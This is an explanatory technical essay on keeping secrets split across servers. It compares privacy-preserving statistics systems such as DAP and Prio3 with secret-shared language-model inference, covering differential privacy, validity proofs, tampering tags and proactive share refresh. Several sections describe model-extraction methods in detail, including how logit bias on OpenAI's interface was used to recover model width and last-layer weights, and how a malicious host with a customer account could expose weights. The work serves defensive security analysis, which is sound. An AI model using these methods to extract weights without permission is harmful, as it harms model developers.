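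Both servers add noise, so one honest server is enough to protect the clients. The combined noise causes a typical error (standard deviation) of about 2, and the published total is within 5 of the truth about 99% of the time. On a count of 2,000, an error of 2 is 0.1%. The noise doesn't grow with the batch, so larger batches give more accurate percentages. Cook also describes a proposal by Ben Case and Martin Thomson in which the servers jointly generate one random number that neither learns, so noise is added to the total only once.

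Without secret sharing, each browser would have to randomise its own answer before sending it, and at ε = 1 it would send the wrong answer 27% of the time. The collector could correct for this on average, but the typical error over 100,000 reports would be about 300, compared with 2 under secret sharing.

### Repeated queries

Every further release about the same record weakens the protection. If a record contributes to two totals, each with ε = 1, the pair is differentially private with ε = 2, and the ratio of probabilities can reach 7.4. For k releases with the same ε, the combined ε is at most k × ε, and more careful accounting can often show that it is lower.

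*A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, a page by Ted on a privacy research blog, describes a LinkedIn service that answers marketers' questions. Each answer has ε = 0.15, and a monthly cap limits each analyst to a total ε of 34.9. At the cap, the inequality allows a ratio of more than 10¹⁵, so by itself it guarantees almost nothing. LinkedIn also gives the same noisy answer when an analyst repeats a question on the same day. With fresh noise each time, the analyst could average out the noise by asking repeatedly.

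DAP's rules keep the sum of ε low for each report, because each report goes into only one total. But one person may send many reports. If a browser reports the same fact every day at ε = 1, the sum reaches 30 after 30 days by simple addition.

### Which services use it

Differential privacy is optional in DAP. *Differential Privacy Mechanisms for DAP* (Chen, McMillan and colleagues, 2023) calls it a stronger property than systems like DAP are designed to achieve. Divvi Up's software supports it, and Cook shows a sample task with ε = 1 and a minimum batch of 100 reports. But Pitman's announcement of the service's work for Firefox, *Divvi Up is providing privacy-preserving metrics for Firefox* (2023), describes only splitting and adding, and does not mention noise.

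Three other systems that split reports between two servers do add noise:

| System | Who adds noise | Published parameters |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 exposure notification statistics | Each phone | ε = 8 for one report; below 1.02 for a total over 100,000 reports, with δ below one in a million |
| Apple's statistics on popular photo locations | Each phone and both servers | ε = 1, δ = 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
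| Firefox trial for measuring advertisements | Both servers | None in the announcement |

Apple and Google's *Exposure Notification Privacy-preserving Analytics (ENPA)* (2021) describes the first system, which told health authorities how often phones had warned their owners of a possible infection. Before splitting its report, each phone flips every digit with a probability of about 1 in 3,000. This gives weak protection to anyone whose report could be read, since ε = 8 allows a report to be nearly 3,000 times as likely under one answer as under another. But the authority sees only totals, where the other phones' flips help to hide each phone's answer. With a million reports, the limit on ε falls to 0.23. With only 10,000, it stays at 8 for the same δ.

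Ted points out that Apple and Google do not specify how many totals a phone contributes to, or whether the guarantee covers a person or a single report. Without this information, nobody can calculate the total ε for one user from these numbers.

Apple's *Learning Iconic Scenes with Differential Privacy* describes the second system, which learns what kinds of photos people take at popular places. Each phone randomly picks one combination of place and category, such as Central Park and "person", and the servers release totals for cohorts of 150,000 phones. Apple first tried adding noise only on the phones, but this required so much noise that only the most common combinations were visible. The ε and δ in the table come from Ted, who again could not find out what counts as one record.

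In the Firefox trial, Mozilla and Divvi Up each added noise to their half of the total. According to Mozilla's *Privacy-Preserving Attribution*, the first test covered only advertisements for Mozilla's VPN on one of its own websites. In W3C's *Attribution Level 1* (2026), a later draft of a standard browser interface for such measurements, the aggregation service adds noise to the totals. A draft at the IETF would extend DAP with a privacy budget, which caps the total ε.

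### Why this doesn't work for a model

A split model can't follow DAP's rules on single use and minimum batch size. The hosts need the same weights for every query, so if they could use each secret only once, the model would stop after one token. A minimum batch size would combine many customers' answers into one total, which would be useless to all of them.

Adding noise doesn't work either. The developer wants to hide the whole model, so the protected record would have to be the whole model. D and D′ could then be any two models, and the service would have to give nearly the same answers whichever one it ran.

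Suppose one model answers a question with yes and another answers no. At ε = 1, the service can be at most 2.72 times as likely to answer yes when it runs the first model as when it runs the second. If it is equally reliable with both models, it can return the model's real answer at most 73% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The developer would also have to divide ε among all questions. If ε = 1 is split equally over 100 questions, each gets 0.01, and the service can return the real answer at most 50.25% of the time.

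A language model does worse because it chooses each token from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, and for every token, some possible model would choose it. Suppose that at ε = 1 the service returned the right token with probability p, whichever model it ran. Then when it ran any one model, it would have to return each of the 100,000 tokens with probability at least p/2.72. These probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so p is at most 0.003%. To return the right token 99% of the time, the service would need an ε of at least 11.5 per token, which adds up to 2,300 for a 200-token answer.

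The developer could accept a weaker guarantee that treats a single weight as the record. Changing one weight in a trillion hardly affects the answers, so a very small ε might be possible, say one millionth. But two unrelated models differ in all their weights, and the ε for a trillion changes adds up to a million. The guarantee would hold, but it would not stop anyone from reconstructing the model.

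Developers use differential privacy in machine learning to protect the training data. According to Ted, Google trains the next-word prediction models for its Gboard keyboard with an ε between 0.69 and 10.61, depending on the language. This protects the people whose typing Google used, and would still do so if Google published the weights.

### Working out weights from answers

Model extraction means recovering a model's weights, or a close imitation of the model, from its answers. It is easiest for a single linear layer. Suppose a layer multiplies three inputs by three secret weights and adds up the results. The input (1, 0, 0) returns the first weight, (0, 1, 0) the second and (0, 0, 1) the third. A layer with d inputs takes d such queries, even if it has many outputs, because each query reveals one weight for every output.

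Activation functions make the weights harder to recover from the outputs, because the output is no longer a linear function of the input. But a network with ReLU is still linear as long as no value entering a ReLU changes sign. Researchers have recovered small ReLU networks by changing the inputs slightly and measuring how the output changed.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, explain why such methods fail on commercial language models. A user can't change a word by a tiny amount, and the models use other activation functions, have more complicated layers, and are orders of magnitude larger than any network researchers had extracted.

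The team therefore attacked only the last layer, which is linear. A language model turns the prompt into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The last layer multiplies this list by a table of weights to give every token in the vocabulary a score. In LLaMA-7B, the hidden state has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

Suppose the hidden state is a single number and there are three tokens, with weights 2, −1 and 3. A hidden state of 5 gives the scores 10, −5 and 15, and a hidden state of 2 gives 4, −2 and 6. Every list of scores the model can produce is a multiple of the first. An attacker who notices this knows that the hidden state has one number and that the weights are in the ratio 2 : −1 : 3. The scale remains unknown, because doubling the weights and halving the hidden state would give the same scores.

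If the model's hidden state has h numbers, every list of scores is a combination of h others. The attacker collects lists until any new one is a combination of those already collected. The number collected by then is h, the model's width. For the open model Pythia-1.4B, this happened at 2,048 lists, which matches its true width. The lists also reveal the table of weights, except for an unknown mixing of its columns, which corresponds to the unknown scale in the small example.

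Commercial services did not show all the scores. OpenAI's interface returned the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and it let users raise or lower the scores of up to 300 tokens, a feature called logit bias. Carlini and colleagues raised four tokens at a time until they appeared among the top five, compared each with a fifth token that served as a reference, and repeated this for the whole vocabulary. OpenAI gave them permission to attack five of its models, including these four:

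| Model | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that the widths were correct. The team did not extract the last layer of the GPT-3.5 models, to keep their weights secure, and deleted the data from the other attacks.

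The last layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA-7B, it has 131 million weights, less than 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers below it, since those are not linear. In November 2024, *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* still described successful attacks on large language models as stealing "isolated components", with the last layer as the most striking example.

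### Noise, rounding and hidden probabilities

Even if the developer can't have a mathematical guarantee, it could try to make extraction too expensive, though for a linear layer this works only up to a point. If the service rounds its outputs to one decimal place, an input of 1 reveals a weight of 0.437 only as 0.4, but an input of 1,000 returns 437. If the service adds fresh noise with a typical size of 1 to each output, averaging the results of 10,000 identical queries reduces the typical error to 0.01. That hundredfold gain in precision takes 10,000 times as many queries, which may be enough to deter an attacker who pays for each one.

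Hiding a language model's token probabilities gave only limited protection. An attacker who sees only the chosen token can raise another token's score until that token appears in the answer, and the increase needed shows the original gap between the two scores. The best version of this attack took 3.7 queries per score, about fifteen times the 0.25 needed when the probabilities were visible, and was nearly as precise.

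All the attacks in the paper depend on logit bias, so removing that feature would stop them, though some customers use it to control the format of their output. Carlini and colleagues warn that other settings, such as randomness, could also leak scores over many queries. They expect adding enough noise would prevent the attack too, but could make the model less useful. OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after learning of the attack, to block it or make it more expensive.

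A split model could easily be more exposed than these services were. If users of a system such as Otak put together the full list of scores, they get more than any commercial interface that Carlini and colleagues knew of offered, and slightly more than 4,096 queries would reveal the last layer of LLaMA-7B. To prevent this, the hosts have to choose the token while the scores are still hidden. Finding the highest score in a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 17 levels of comparisons for every token of the answer.

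Hiding the queries also removes a defence. An ordinary provider can look for customers whose queries resemble an attack, although such detectors are often easy to fool, according to Carlini and colleagues. The hosts of a split model can't read the queries, so they would need another secure computation to run a detector. They can still count each customer's queries and set a limit.

### Exact copies and imitations

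To copy a large model exactly from its outputs, an attacker would need at least about one token per weight. A trillion 16-bit weights hold 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, and a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits. The attacker therefore needs at least 9.6 × 10¹¹ tokens, or nearly five billion answers of 200 tokens.

This assumes that the weights are incompressible, meaning that no shorter description of them exists. Large production models often store each weight in only 4 or 8 bits, and with 4 bits the minimum falls to 2.4 × 10¹¹ tokens. Visible probabilities also lower the minimum. In the attack on OpenAI's models, each query revealed four scores with about 23 bits of precision each, or 92 bits in total, more than five times as much as a token of text. Ordinary text raises the minimum because it is predictable and carries far less than 16.6 bits per token. The minimum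 only measures how much information the attacker must collect, and there may be no known practical way to turn that information back into weights.

A 200-token answer can carry up to 3,300 bits. Other services that guard a long-term secret release much less each time. For example, an iris-matching service returns a yes or no, and a signing service returns a single digital signature.

Most attackers don't need an exact copy. Carlini and colleagues distinguish between fidelity, where the stolen model gives the same output as the original for every input, and accuracy, where it only has to perform as well on some set of tasks. Attackers who want accuracy usually use distillation, which trains one model on another's answers. Developers also use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models.

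Distillation needs far less text because the imitator doesn't have to recover the original weights. Very different weights can produce equally good answers, and the imitator can start from an open-weight model that can already use the language and reproduce many of the facts. The answers only have to improve that model where the original is better, on the tasks that matter to the imitator. A million answers of 200 tokens contain at most about 415 MB of information, compared with 2 TB for the weights. That is too little to determine the original model, but it may be enough to train another one to write similar code or solve similar problems.

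Splitting the weights doesn't prevent this, since a paying customer gets the same text from a split model as from an ordinary one. At the moment, the main obstacle would be that split models are slow. FuseFSS took 8.9 seconds for one pass through LLaMA-7B, and at that speed a single pair of servers would need 56 years to produce those million answers. But this protection would disappear as the technology improved, and until then split models would also be too slow for legitimate customers.

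For a developer, the value of splitting the weights therefore depends on how much worse a stolen copy would be than an imitation. A thief with the weights has the complete model, including abilities that no one has yet thought to ask about, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards and run it without limits. An imitator pays for every answer, gets only the abilities those answers cover, and leaves a record of queries that the hosts can count. Carlini and colleagues left open whether extracting weights through queries is a greater threat to developers than distillation is.

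## What can a dishonest client or server do?

Secret sharing hides a number from anyone who holds only one share, but it doesn't ensure that clients send true numbers or that servers calculate correctly. Cheating mostly makes the totals wrong in a statistics service, but it can expose the weights of a secret-shared model.

### False reports

A client in DAP can submit a false value as long as it is within the permitted range. Geoghegan and colleagues give the example of a survey of people's heights that accepts values from 80 to 250 cm. Anyone can falsely report 250 cm, and can do so many times. If 1,000 honest people have an average height of 170 cm, 100 false reports of 250 cm raise the average to 177 cm. Any survey has this problem, and DAP does not try to solve it.

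False reports can also threaten privacy. The subtraction attack on a batch works only if the collector knows all the reports but one, which is easiest if it fabricates them itself. The Leader is in the best position to do this because it receives all the reports and can leave out the genuine ones it doesn't want. If it can choose the batches, it can also fill one with reports from a single client.

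Operators can make this harder by requiring clients to identify themselves and limiting how many reports each may send. The Helper has no direct contact with clients, so each report must carry a token that both servers can check. Alternatively, a proxy can remove internet addresses from the reports, so the Leader can't tell which one came from its target. DAP doesn't require either measure, partly because an app without user accounts has no obvious way to identify its clients.

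### How a validity proof works

Prio3's validity proof keeps each lie within the permitted range. For a yes-or-no answer x, the client has to convince the servers that x × (x − 1) is 0, which is true only if x is 0 or 1. The method described by Barnes and colleagues works as follows in a simplified version on the clock of eleven:

1. The client draws a random number s, here 4, and takes the straight line w that has the value s at point 0 and x at point 1.
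2. It calculates the curve p(t) = w(t) × (w(t) − 1). At point 1, the curve has the value x × (x − 1).
3. It splits x, s and the curve into shares and sends one set to each server.
4. The servers choose a point that the client can't predict, here 6. Each server calculates its shares of w(6), p(6) and p(1) on its own. The servers then exchange these shares and add them.
5. They accept the report if p(1) is 0 and p(6) equals w(6) × (w(6) − 1).

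| | Honest client, x = 1 | x = 5, correct curve | x = 5, forged curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| w(6) | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| p(1) | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| p(6) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| w(6) × (w(6) − 1) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Result | Accepted | Rejected, p(1) is not 0 | Rejected, last two values differ |

In the last column, the correct curve would reveal the client's cheating, so the client sends 2t² + 2t + 7 instead, which is 0 at point 1. Two different curves of this kind can meet at no more than two points, and the servers miss the cheating only if they happen to choose one of those points. On the small clock, the chance of this can be as high as 2 in 9. With the 64-bit numbers that Prio3 uses for counts, it is about one in nine billion billion.

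The servers don't learn x from w(6), because s was random and could have produced any value there. They never test point 1 this way, since w(1) is the answer itself.

The servers derive the test point from a secret key that they share. They must keep the key from clients, because a client that knew it could forge a curve that passes the test. They must also choose the key before any reports arrive. Otherwise, a dishonest server could look at its share of a report and then choose a key that makes the honest server leak information about the answer.

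### A statistics server that cheats

DAP protects privacy even if one malicious server works with the collector and some of the clients, but the total is correct only if both servers are honest.

In the crash-counting example, the servers passed on the sums 8 and 5, which add up to 2 on the clock. If server A passes on 9 instead of 8, the total becomes 3 and the collector reports an extra crash. Neither the collector nor server B can detect this, because any number is equally plausible as a share. A server can also stop responding, leave out reports or make valid ones fail the check.

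Server A learns nothing by adding 1, though, because the total rises by 1 whatever the browsers reported. The false total may also pose little danger in practice. In Divvi Up, the customer runs one of the servers and wants accurate figures, and ISRG has no obvious reason to falsify them.

Tampering can reveal more when the servers use one result to decide what to count next. Poplar1, the method for finding common answers, counts how many answers begin with each short string, then repeats the count for longer versions of the popular strings. According to Barnes and colleagues, a malicious server working with the collector can make a rare string look popular, so the search continues until it reveals an individual client's answer. They call this a steering attack and say that differential privacy is the only practical general defence.

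### A client that takes part in the calculation

*Muse*, a 2021 paper by Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, showed how much a dishonest client could learn about a neural network when the model's owner and the client compute the answer together, the owner with its weights and the client with its input. Most such protocols assumed that the client was semi-honest, meaning that it follows the protocol's rules. A client that broke the rules could recover the weights with 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack that used only the model's answers. It could also do this for much deeper networks. Chandran, Gupta and colleagues describe the result as extraction of the whole model.

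Attacks that use only a large language model's answers have recovered little more than its last layer. We therefore don't know how many queries it would take to extract the whole model, so we have no number to divide by the ratios of 22 and 312.

The team's defence, also called Muse, attaches a check to the client's shares, and the client gets the data it needs for the next step only if its share passes. Once a query has arrived, Muse takes 1.7 to 2.2 times as long as the equivalent semi-honest protocol and sends 1.4 times as much data. The full overhead is larger, because Muse does most of the extra work before the query arrives. It is still 13.4 to 21 times faster than earlier protocols with the same protection. Muse assumes that the owner's server follows the protocol, which is reasonable when the weights belong to the owner.

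### A host with a customer account

When outside hosts run a split model, the customer only splits the input and adds up the shares of the answer, so a dishonest customer can't interfere with the calculation as Muse's client did. But the hosts can interfere, and a host can also open a customer account.

Suppose the last step of a model multiplies a number from the earlier layers, hidden from both hosts, by a secret weight of 3. If the hidden number is 2, the customer gets 6. If host A adds 1 to its share, the hidden number becomes 3 and the customer gets 9. If host A is also the customer, it can subtract the first answer from the second to get the weight. Host B sees only random-looking numbers and has no reason to suspect anything.

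In the crash count, adding 1 to a share always changed the total by 1. In the model, the secret weight multiplies the change. An ordinary customer can alter only the model's input, so the effect has to pass through every layer, but a host can make a change between any two layers.

The published attack is against protocols in which the client does part of the computing. A host might be able to do something similar, but this is an inference from the arithmetic. A real attack would be harder than this example, because many weights affect each answer and the customer may see only the chosen token. But Otak and FuseFSS assume semi-honest servers, so they offer no guarantee against it.

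If the inference is right, non-collusion is not enough to protect the weights, because host A could recover them without seeing host B's share, even if host B is honest. An intruder who takes over host A's machines and pays for an account could do the same. The hosts can limit the number of queries per customer, but the attacker can open more accounts.

### Inputs that no text could produce

A client could also cheat without a host's help. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers before processing it. If the client does this itself and then splits the numbers into secret shares, the hosts can't tell whether they came from real text. The client could change the numbers by tiny amounts, which would remove one of the obstacles to attacking commercial models that Carlini and colleagues describe.

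A validity proof like the ones in Prio3 might solve this. The client would send each token as a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, all 0 except a single 1. Prio3 already checks lists of this form for histograms. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and 16 bytes per entry, a full share of the list would take 1.6 MB per token, or about 100 MB for 64 tokens. This is less than a thousandth of the 134 GB of random data that FuseFSS uses for an input of that length. The proof would have to be adapted to the inference protocol's arithmetic, and the hosts would have to look up the numbers for each token in secret.

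### Shares that reveal tampering

To stop a dishonest host, the protocol can give every hidden number a tag, which is the number multiplied by a secret key. Each host has only a share of the key and of each tag. Suppose the key is 4 and the hidden number is 2, so the tag is 8. If host A adds 1 to its share of the number, the number becomes 3 and its tag should be 12, which is 1 on the clock. The tag is still 8, so the check fails.

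To hide the change, host A would have to add exactly 4 to its share of the tag, but it can't work out that number without the key. Its chance of guessing correctly is 1 in 11 on the small clock and about 1 in 18 billion billion with a 64-bit key. The tags of two numbers add up to the tag of their sum, and multiplication works if the Beaver triples have tags too. The hosts have to check the tags before they release the answer, so that a cheating host never sees the effect of its change.

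When a check fails, an honest host knows that it didn't cause the failure, but the model's owner may be unable to tell which host did if each blames the other. Either host can also halt the service at any time, because tags protect the weights and expose wrong answers but can't force a host to cooperate.

In the simplest form, every share of a weight also needs a share of a tag. For the model with 1.05 trillion parameters, this would raise the storage per host from 8.4 to 16.8 TB.

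Comparisons need the same protection. SHARK, a protocol presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025, uses function secret sharing with keys that let the hosts detect tampering. *LightShark* (Zeng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls it the state of the art for two-party inference with malicious participants. SHARK's designers had written that they did not know how to make Grotto, whose comparison keys are half the usual size, secure against malicious parties. *LightShark* builds on Grotto and presents the first scheme to do so. Smaller keys would help with language models, because FuseFSS needs its 134 GB even without protection against cheating.

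### Adding a third host

Another approach uses three hosts and assumes at least two are honest. A common method splits each weight into three pieces and gives each host a different pair. No host can reconstruct the weight alone, but each piece is on two hosts, so an honest host can often contradict a dishonest one. Three- and four-party protocols for neural networks generally tolerate one corrupted party, according to Zhang and colleagues.

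The drawback is that any two of the three hosts together hold all the pieces, so three pairs could collude, compared with one pair in a two-host system.

Cheng and colleagues report that Mosformer, a three-party system with this kind of protection, is about as fast as several leading semi-honest systems or faster. The tests used full-scale versions of BERT and GPT-2. The comparison covers only the time after a query arrives and is between systems of different designs, so it doesn't isolate how much the extra protection slows a system down. The models are also small, since even the largest version of GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, about one seven-hundredth as many as the trillion-parameter example.

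### Who prepares the random data

None of these checks helps if the dealer, who supplies the random data, is dishonest. In the earlier multiplication example, both hosts learned that the weight minus a random number a was 7. The dealer knows that a was also 7. If one host tells the dealer what it saw, the dealer can add the two numbers to get 14, which is 3 on the clock, and so learn that the secret weight is 3. The dealer could also give a host the key for the tags, which would let that host tamper undetected.

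Xing, Li and colleagues (2025) identify reliance on a trusted party, the dealer, as a drawback of function secret sharing in *Distributed Function Secret Sharing and Applications*. If the model's owner or trusted hardware does the dealer's work, customers still have to trust whichever one does it. The two computing parties can instead use further cryptography to produce the dealer's data jointly, but this takes much more work. Muse's method for making Beaver triples is 8 to 12.5 times faster than earlier techniques, but preparation still accounts for most of Muse's cryptographic overhead.

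Prio3 doesn't have this problem because each client prepares the random numbers for its own report. A client that reveals them to a server exposes only its own answer.

### Which protection exists at which scale

A statistics service must keep individual answers private even if one server is malicious, and it must reject impossible values, but it can often tolerate the risk of a false total. When a model's weights are split between servers, they must stay secret even if a malicious host is also a customer, and users need some assurance that the model's outputs are correct.

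| | DAP | Split model, semi-honest protocol | Split model, malicious-secure protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the secret safe from one cheating server with client accounts? | Yes | No guarantee | Yes, if the random data is sound |
| Can a cheating server falsify the result unnoticed? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Scale reached | Over 4.5 billion reports | Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters | BERT and GPT-2 |

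Divvi Up's billions of reports show that a protocol with the privacy guarantee in the first column is practical to run at scale. They don't show whether it has withstood an attempt to cheat, so confidence in the guarantee still rests on the security proofs. For split models, the tests on the largest models used protocols that assume honest behaviour, and protocols without this assumption have been tested only on much smaller models. To protect a current frontier model from a dishonest host, a developer would need a protocol that doesn't assume honesty and that works on a model more than a hundred times larger than any in these tests.

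## How long must the servers keep the secret apart?

Divvi Up has been running for more than three years, but its servers need each report only until they have added it to a total. The hosts of a split model need the same weights for as long as the service runs. That gives a thief far more time to collect both shares, although the hosts can shorten this time by regularly replacing the shares with new ones.

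### From upload to total

In DAP, the protocol by Geoghegan and colleagues, a report goes through four steps:

1. The client encrypts each share for its server and uploads both to the Leader, which may store them for a while.
2. The two servers check the report. With Prio3, they can do this as soon as it arrives. With Poplar1, they usually have to wait until the collector has chosen which strings to count.
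3. If the report is valid, each server adds its share to a running total for the batch and stores the report's random ID.
4. Once the batch is large enough, the collector requests the result and receives both running totals. After that, the servers reject any further reports for the batch.

After step 3, the servers no longer need the report itself. For the three browsers in the crash-counting example, the running totals develop like this:

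| After adding | Server A's total | Server B's total | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser 1 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Browser 2 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Browser 3 | 8 | 5 | 2 |

Suppose each server deletes a share as soon as it has added it to its running total. A thief who breaks into both servers at the end gets the final totals, 8 and 5, and learns that two browsers crashed, but not which ones. A thief who breaks in right after the first report learns Browser 1's answer, because the totals are still only its two shares. A thief who copies both totals before and after the third report can subtract the earlier totals from the later ones to learn Browser 3's answer. Frequent backups of the running totals would therefore reveal almost as much as the reports.

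### Deleting reports

According to Geoghegan and colleagues, the servers don't have to store complete reports. Each server needs only its running total for every batch, a record of whether the collector has received that total, and the report IDs, which it uses to recognise repeats. A server may delete old IDs as long as it rejects any report it can no longer check for repeats. If a task has a fixed end date, the servers may delete all its data after that date, once the collector has had time to fetch the last results.

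The draft permits this deletion but does not require it. Janus, the software behind Divvi Up, includes a garbage collector, which is code that removes data no longer needed. But users can't check that an operator runs it, or that no copy survives in a log or a backup. An operator could delete a file in front of an auditor and still have a copy elsewhere.

If one server deletes its share, the other server's share is useless unless someone has kept an encrypted copy of the deleted share. The Leader can keep one because the Helper's encrypted share passes through it. If the Helper's decryption key later leaks, the Leader can read the share and combine it with its own, even if the Helper deleted everything on time.

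How many reports this endangers depends on how long the Helper uses each key. If it used the same key for three years, a single leak could expose three years of reports. Clients typically store a server's public key for some days instead of fetching it for every report. Geoghegan and colleagues advise servers to accept reports under an old key for at least twice that time. In their draft's example, clients store the key for one day, so the server would need the old key for at least two more days. It can then delete the key, which makes the recorded shares unreadable.

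Even deleting the keys may not protect recordings forever. The encryption method that DAP requires by default uses X25519, which a sufficiently large quantum computer could break. The secret sharing doesn't have this weakness. An outsider who records internet traffic would also have to break HTTPS, a second layer of encryption.

### A thief who takes one share at a time

The hosts of a split model can't delete the weights after use. Suppose a thief copies host A's shares in January, and the host notices and shuts the thief out in February. The thief still has the copy, and getting into host B two years later would give them the whole model, even though they were never inside both hosts at once.

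*How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991) introduced a model of an attacker that cryptographers call a mobile adversary. The attacker moves through a network like a computer virus. Operators find and clean infected machines as fast as it infects new ones, so it never controls more than a fraction of the machines at once, but it may reach all of them over time.

A developer can't replace stolen model weights the way a user replaces a stolen password, because different weights make a different model. *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) addresses this problem for other secrets that have to last, such as cryptographic master keys, medical records and the formula for Coca-Cola. In its scheme, the servers periodically replace all the shares without changing the secret, and old shares don't combine with new ones. If a secret has to last five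 years and the servers refresh its shares every week, an attacker has one week, rather than five years, to break into enough servers.

### Refreshing one weight

In the multiplication example, hosts A and B had a weight of 3 in the shares 9 and 5, on a clock of eleven. They can refresh it as follows, in a simplified version for two hosts:

1. Host A draws a random number, here 4, and sends it to host B. Host A subtracts 4 from its share and host B adds 4.
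2. Host B draws another, here 8, and sends it to host A. Host B subtracts 8 from its share and host A adds 8.
3. Both hosts erase their old shares and the two random numbers.

| | Host A's share | Host B's share | Sum on the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| After | 2 | 1 | 3 |

A thief who has host A's old share and host B's new one gets 9 + 1 = 10, but learns nothing about the weight because the change was random. One random number would be enough if host A drew it properly, but using two keeps the refresh secure even if one host's random numbers are predictable.

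The refresh doesn't help if the thief is inside either host during it. A thief who took the 9 and then sees the 4 and the 8 can calculate the new share, 2. Herzberg and colleagues therefore treat a server that an attacker controls during a refresh as compromised both before and after it. Their servers also replace their encryption keys each time, so that a thief with an old key can't decrypt the next refresh from outside.

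Someone also has to remove the thief, which Herzberg and colleagues assume is possible, for example by rebooting the server. Their protocol exposes servers that send false messages, but a thief who only reads data sends none, so the hosts would have to reinstall their machines from trusted software before every refresh, whether or not they had noticed an attack. An attacker could also try to delay the refresh by slowing down the machines or the network. In *APSS*, Zhou, Schneider and Van Renesse present a refresh protocol that is less vulnerable to such attacks because it does not rely on messages arriving on time.

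When the hosts of a split model replace the shares of the weights, they also have to refresh the shares of the masks and replace any unused random data that depends on them. In the multiplication example, anyone who knew the masked weight, 7, and both shares of the mask, 1 and 6, could add them up to get the weight. If the hosts reuse the same mask for every query to save traffic and never refresh its shares, a thief can take the 7 and the 1 from host A in January and the 6 from host B two years later.

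### Refreshing a trillion weights

For the model with 1.05 trillion parameters, each host has 8.4 TB of shares. If the hosts refresh them by sending each other a random number for every weight, each host sends 8.4 TB, which takes about 2.3 hours at 1 GB per second or 5.8 hours at 400 MB per second. The calculation is one addition and one subtraction per weight, which the GPUs that hold the shares could finish in seconds. Refreshing the masks as well would double these amounts.

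The hosts can avoid nearly all the traffic by exchanging short random seeds and generating the numbers from them, as the Helper does in Prio3. Each host then has to generate 16.8 TB of random numbers from the two seeds, which takes 28 minutes at 10 GB per second. But the seeds are much easier to steal than the numbers. A thief with both 32-byte seeds can convert all the old shares into new ones, so the hosts have to erase the seeds immediately.

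A monthly refresh therefore looks practical. The hosts could refresh one table of weights at a time, as long as both switch to the new shares at the same moment.

A dishonest host can use the refresh to damage the model. If host A tells host B that it drew a 4 but subtracts 5 from its own share, the weight becomes 2, and host B sees nothing unusual. Herzberg and colleagues detect this by having every server check the others' numbers with modular exponentiation. That takes little computation for a single master key, but if one exponentiation takes 50 microseconds, doing one for each weight would keep a processor core busy for 20 months, or 1,000 cores for about 15 hours. Checking with the tags that protect shares from tampering during a query would take less computation. If a host does ruin the shares, the developer can make new ones from its copy of the original weights.

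Herzberg and colleagues' security proof also assumes that an attacker controls fewer than half of the servers in any period. Two servers don't meet this condition once an attacker controls one of them, so they need a scheme that works without an honest majority. Dolev, ElDefrawy and colleagues (2016) study this problem in *Brief Announcement*.

### Old backups

Even after a refresh, old shares reveal the weight to anyone who has both of them. Suppose the hosts refresh their shares every month and each makes a backup in January. A thief who finds both January backups in December can still add the 9 to the 5 and get the weight. After three years of monthly backups, there would be 36 such pairs, and any one of them would reveal the weight.

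To prevent this, at least one host has to erase its share from every period. The model is then protected even if the other host keeps all of its shares. But the developer can't verify that a host has erased its old shares, just as a Firefox user can't verify that a statistics server has deleted a report.

Unlike the custodian of an irreplaceable secret, a model's host doesn't need backups, because the developer can send it new shares after a disk failure. If the host wants backups so it can restart faster, it can encrypt each month's copy with a new key and destroy that key at the next refresh. Erasing a short key is easier than erasing 8.4 TB spread over many disks.

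The developer also has to deliver the original shares to the servers. Someone who records both encrypted deliveries and later obtains the keys has a matching pair of shares, and no refresh can undo that. The developer could avoid this by delivering one of the shares on physical disks.

### How much a refresh reduces the risk

To compare the arrangements, suppose that a thief has a 5% chance per year of breaking into each server, and that the break-ins are independent. The real chance could be much higher or lower.

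If each server has a 5% chance of a break-in each year, its chance of at least one over three years is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. If the shares are never refreshed, a thief can steal them at different times and still combine them. Assuming the break-ins are independent, the chance that the thief gets both shares in that time is 0.143², or about 2.0%.

If the hosts refresh the shares every month and expel any intruder, the thief has to break into both servers in the same month. The chance of a break-in in a given month is 0.43% for one server and about 0.0018% for both. Over 36 months, the chance for both adds up to about 0.07%, or 1 in 1,500.

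If a statistics service deletes each report within a week, a thief has to break into both servers during that week. The chance of this is about one in a million.

| What the thief wants | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| An ordinary model on one server, over three years | 14.3% |
| A split model without refresh, over three years | 2.0% |
| A split model with monthly refresh, over three years | 0.07% |
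| A split model with weekly refresh, over three years | 0.015% |
| One week's reports | 0.0001% |

The last row covers a much shorter time than the others. Over three years, a statistics service handles 156 weeks of reports, and the chance that a thief gets at least one week's worth is about 0.015%, the same as for a model with weekly refresh. The long life of the weights therefore need not make a theft more likely, but it does make the loss worse, because a thief who succeeds once gets the whole model instead of one week of reports.

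These figures assume that the hosts expel the thief. A thief who stays inside host A unnoticed can copy every new share until they can break into host B, so the risk goes back to 2.0%. If the hosts expel intruders only after each refresh, every break-in affects two months, and the risk over three years is about 0.19% instead of 0.07%.

Independence between the hosts matters even more. Suppose one in ten break-ins exploits a flaw that both hosts share, so the thief has a 0.5% chance per year of getting into both at once. Over three years, this adds up to about 1.5%, and no refresh schedule reduces it. The same flaw would raise the risk for one week's reports from one in a million to about one in 10,000.

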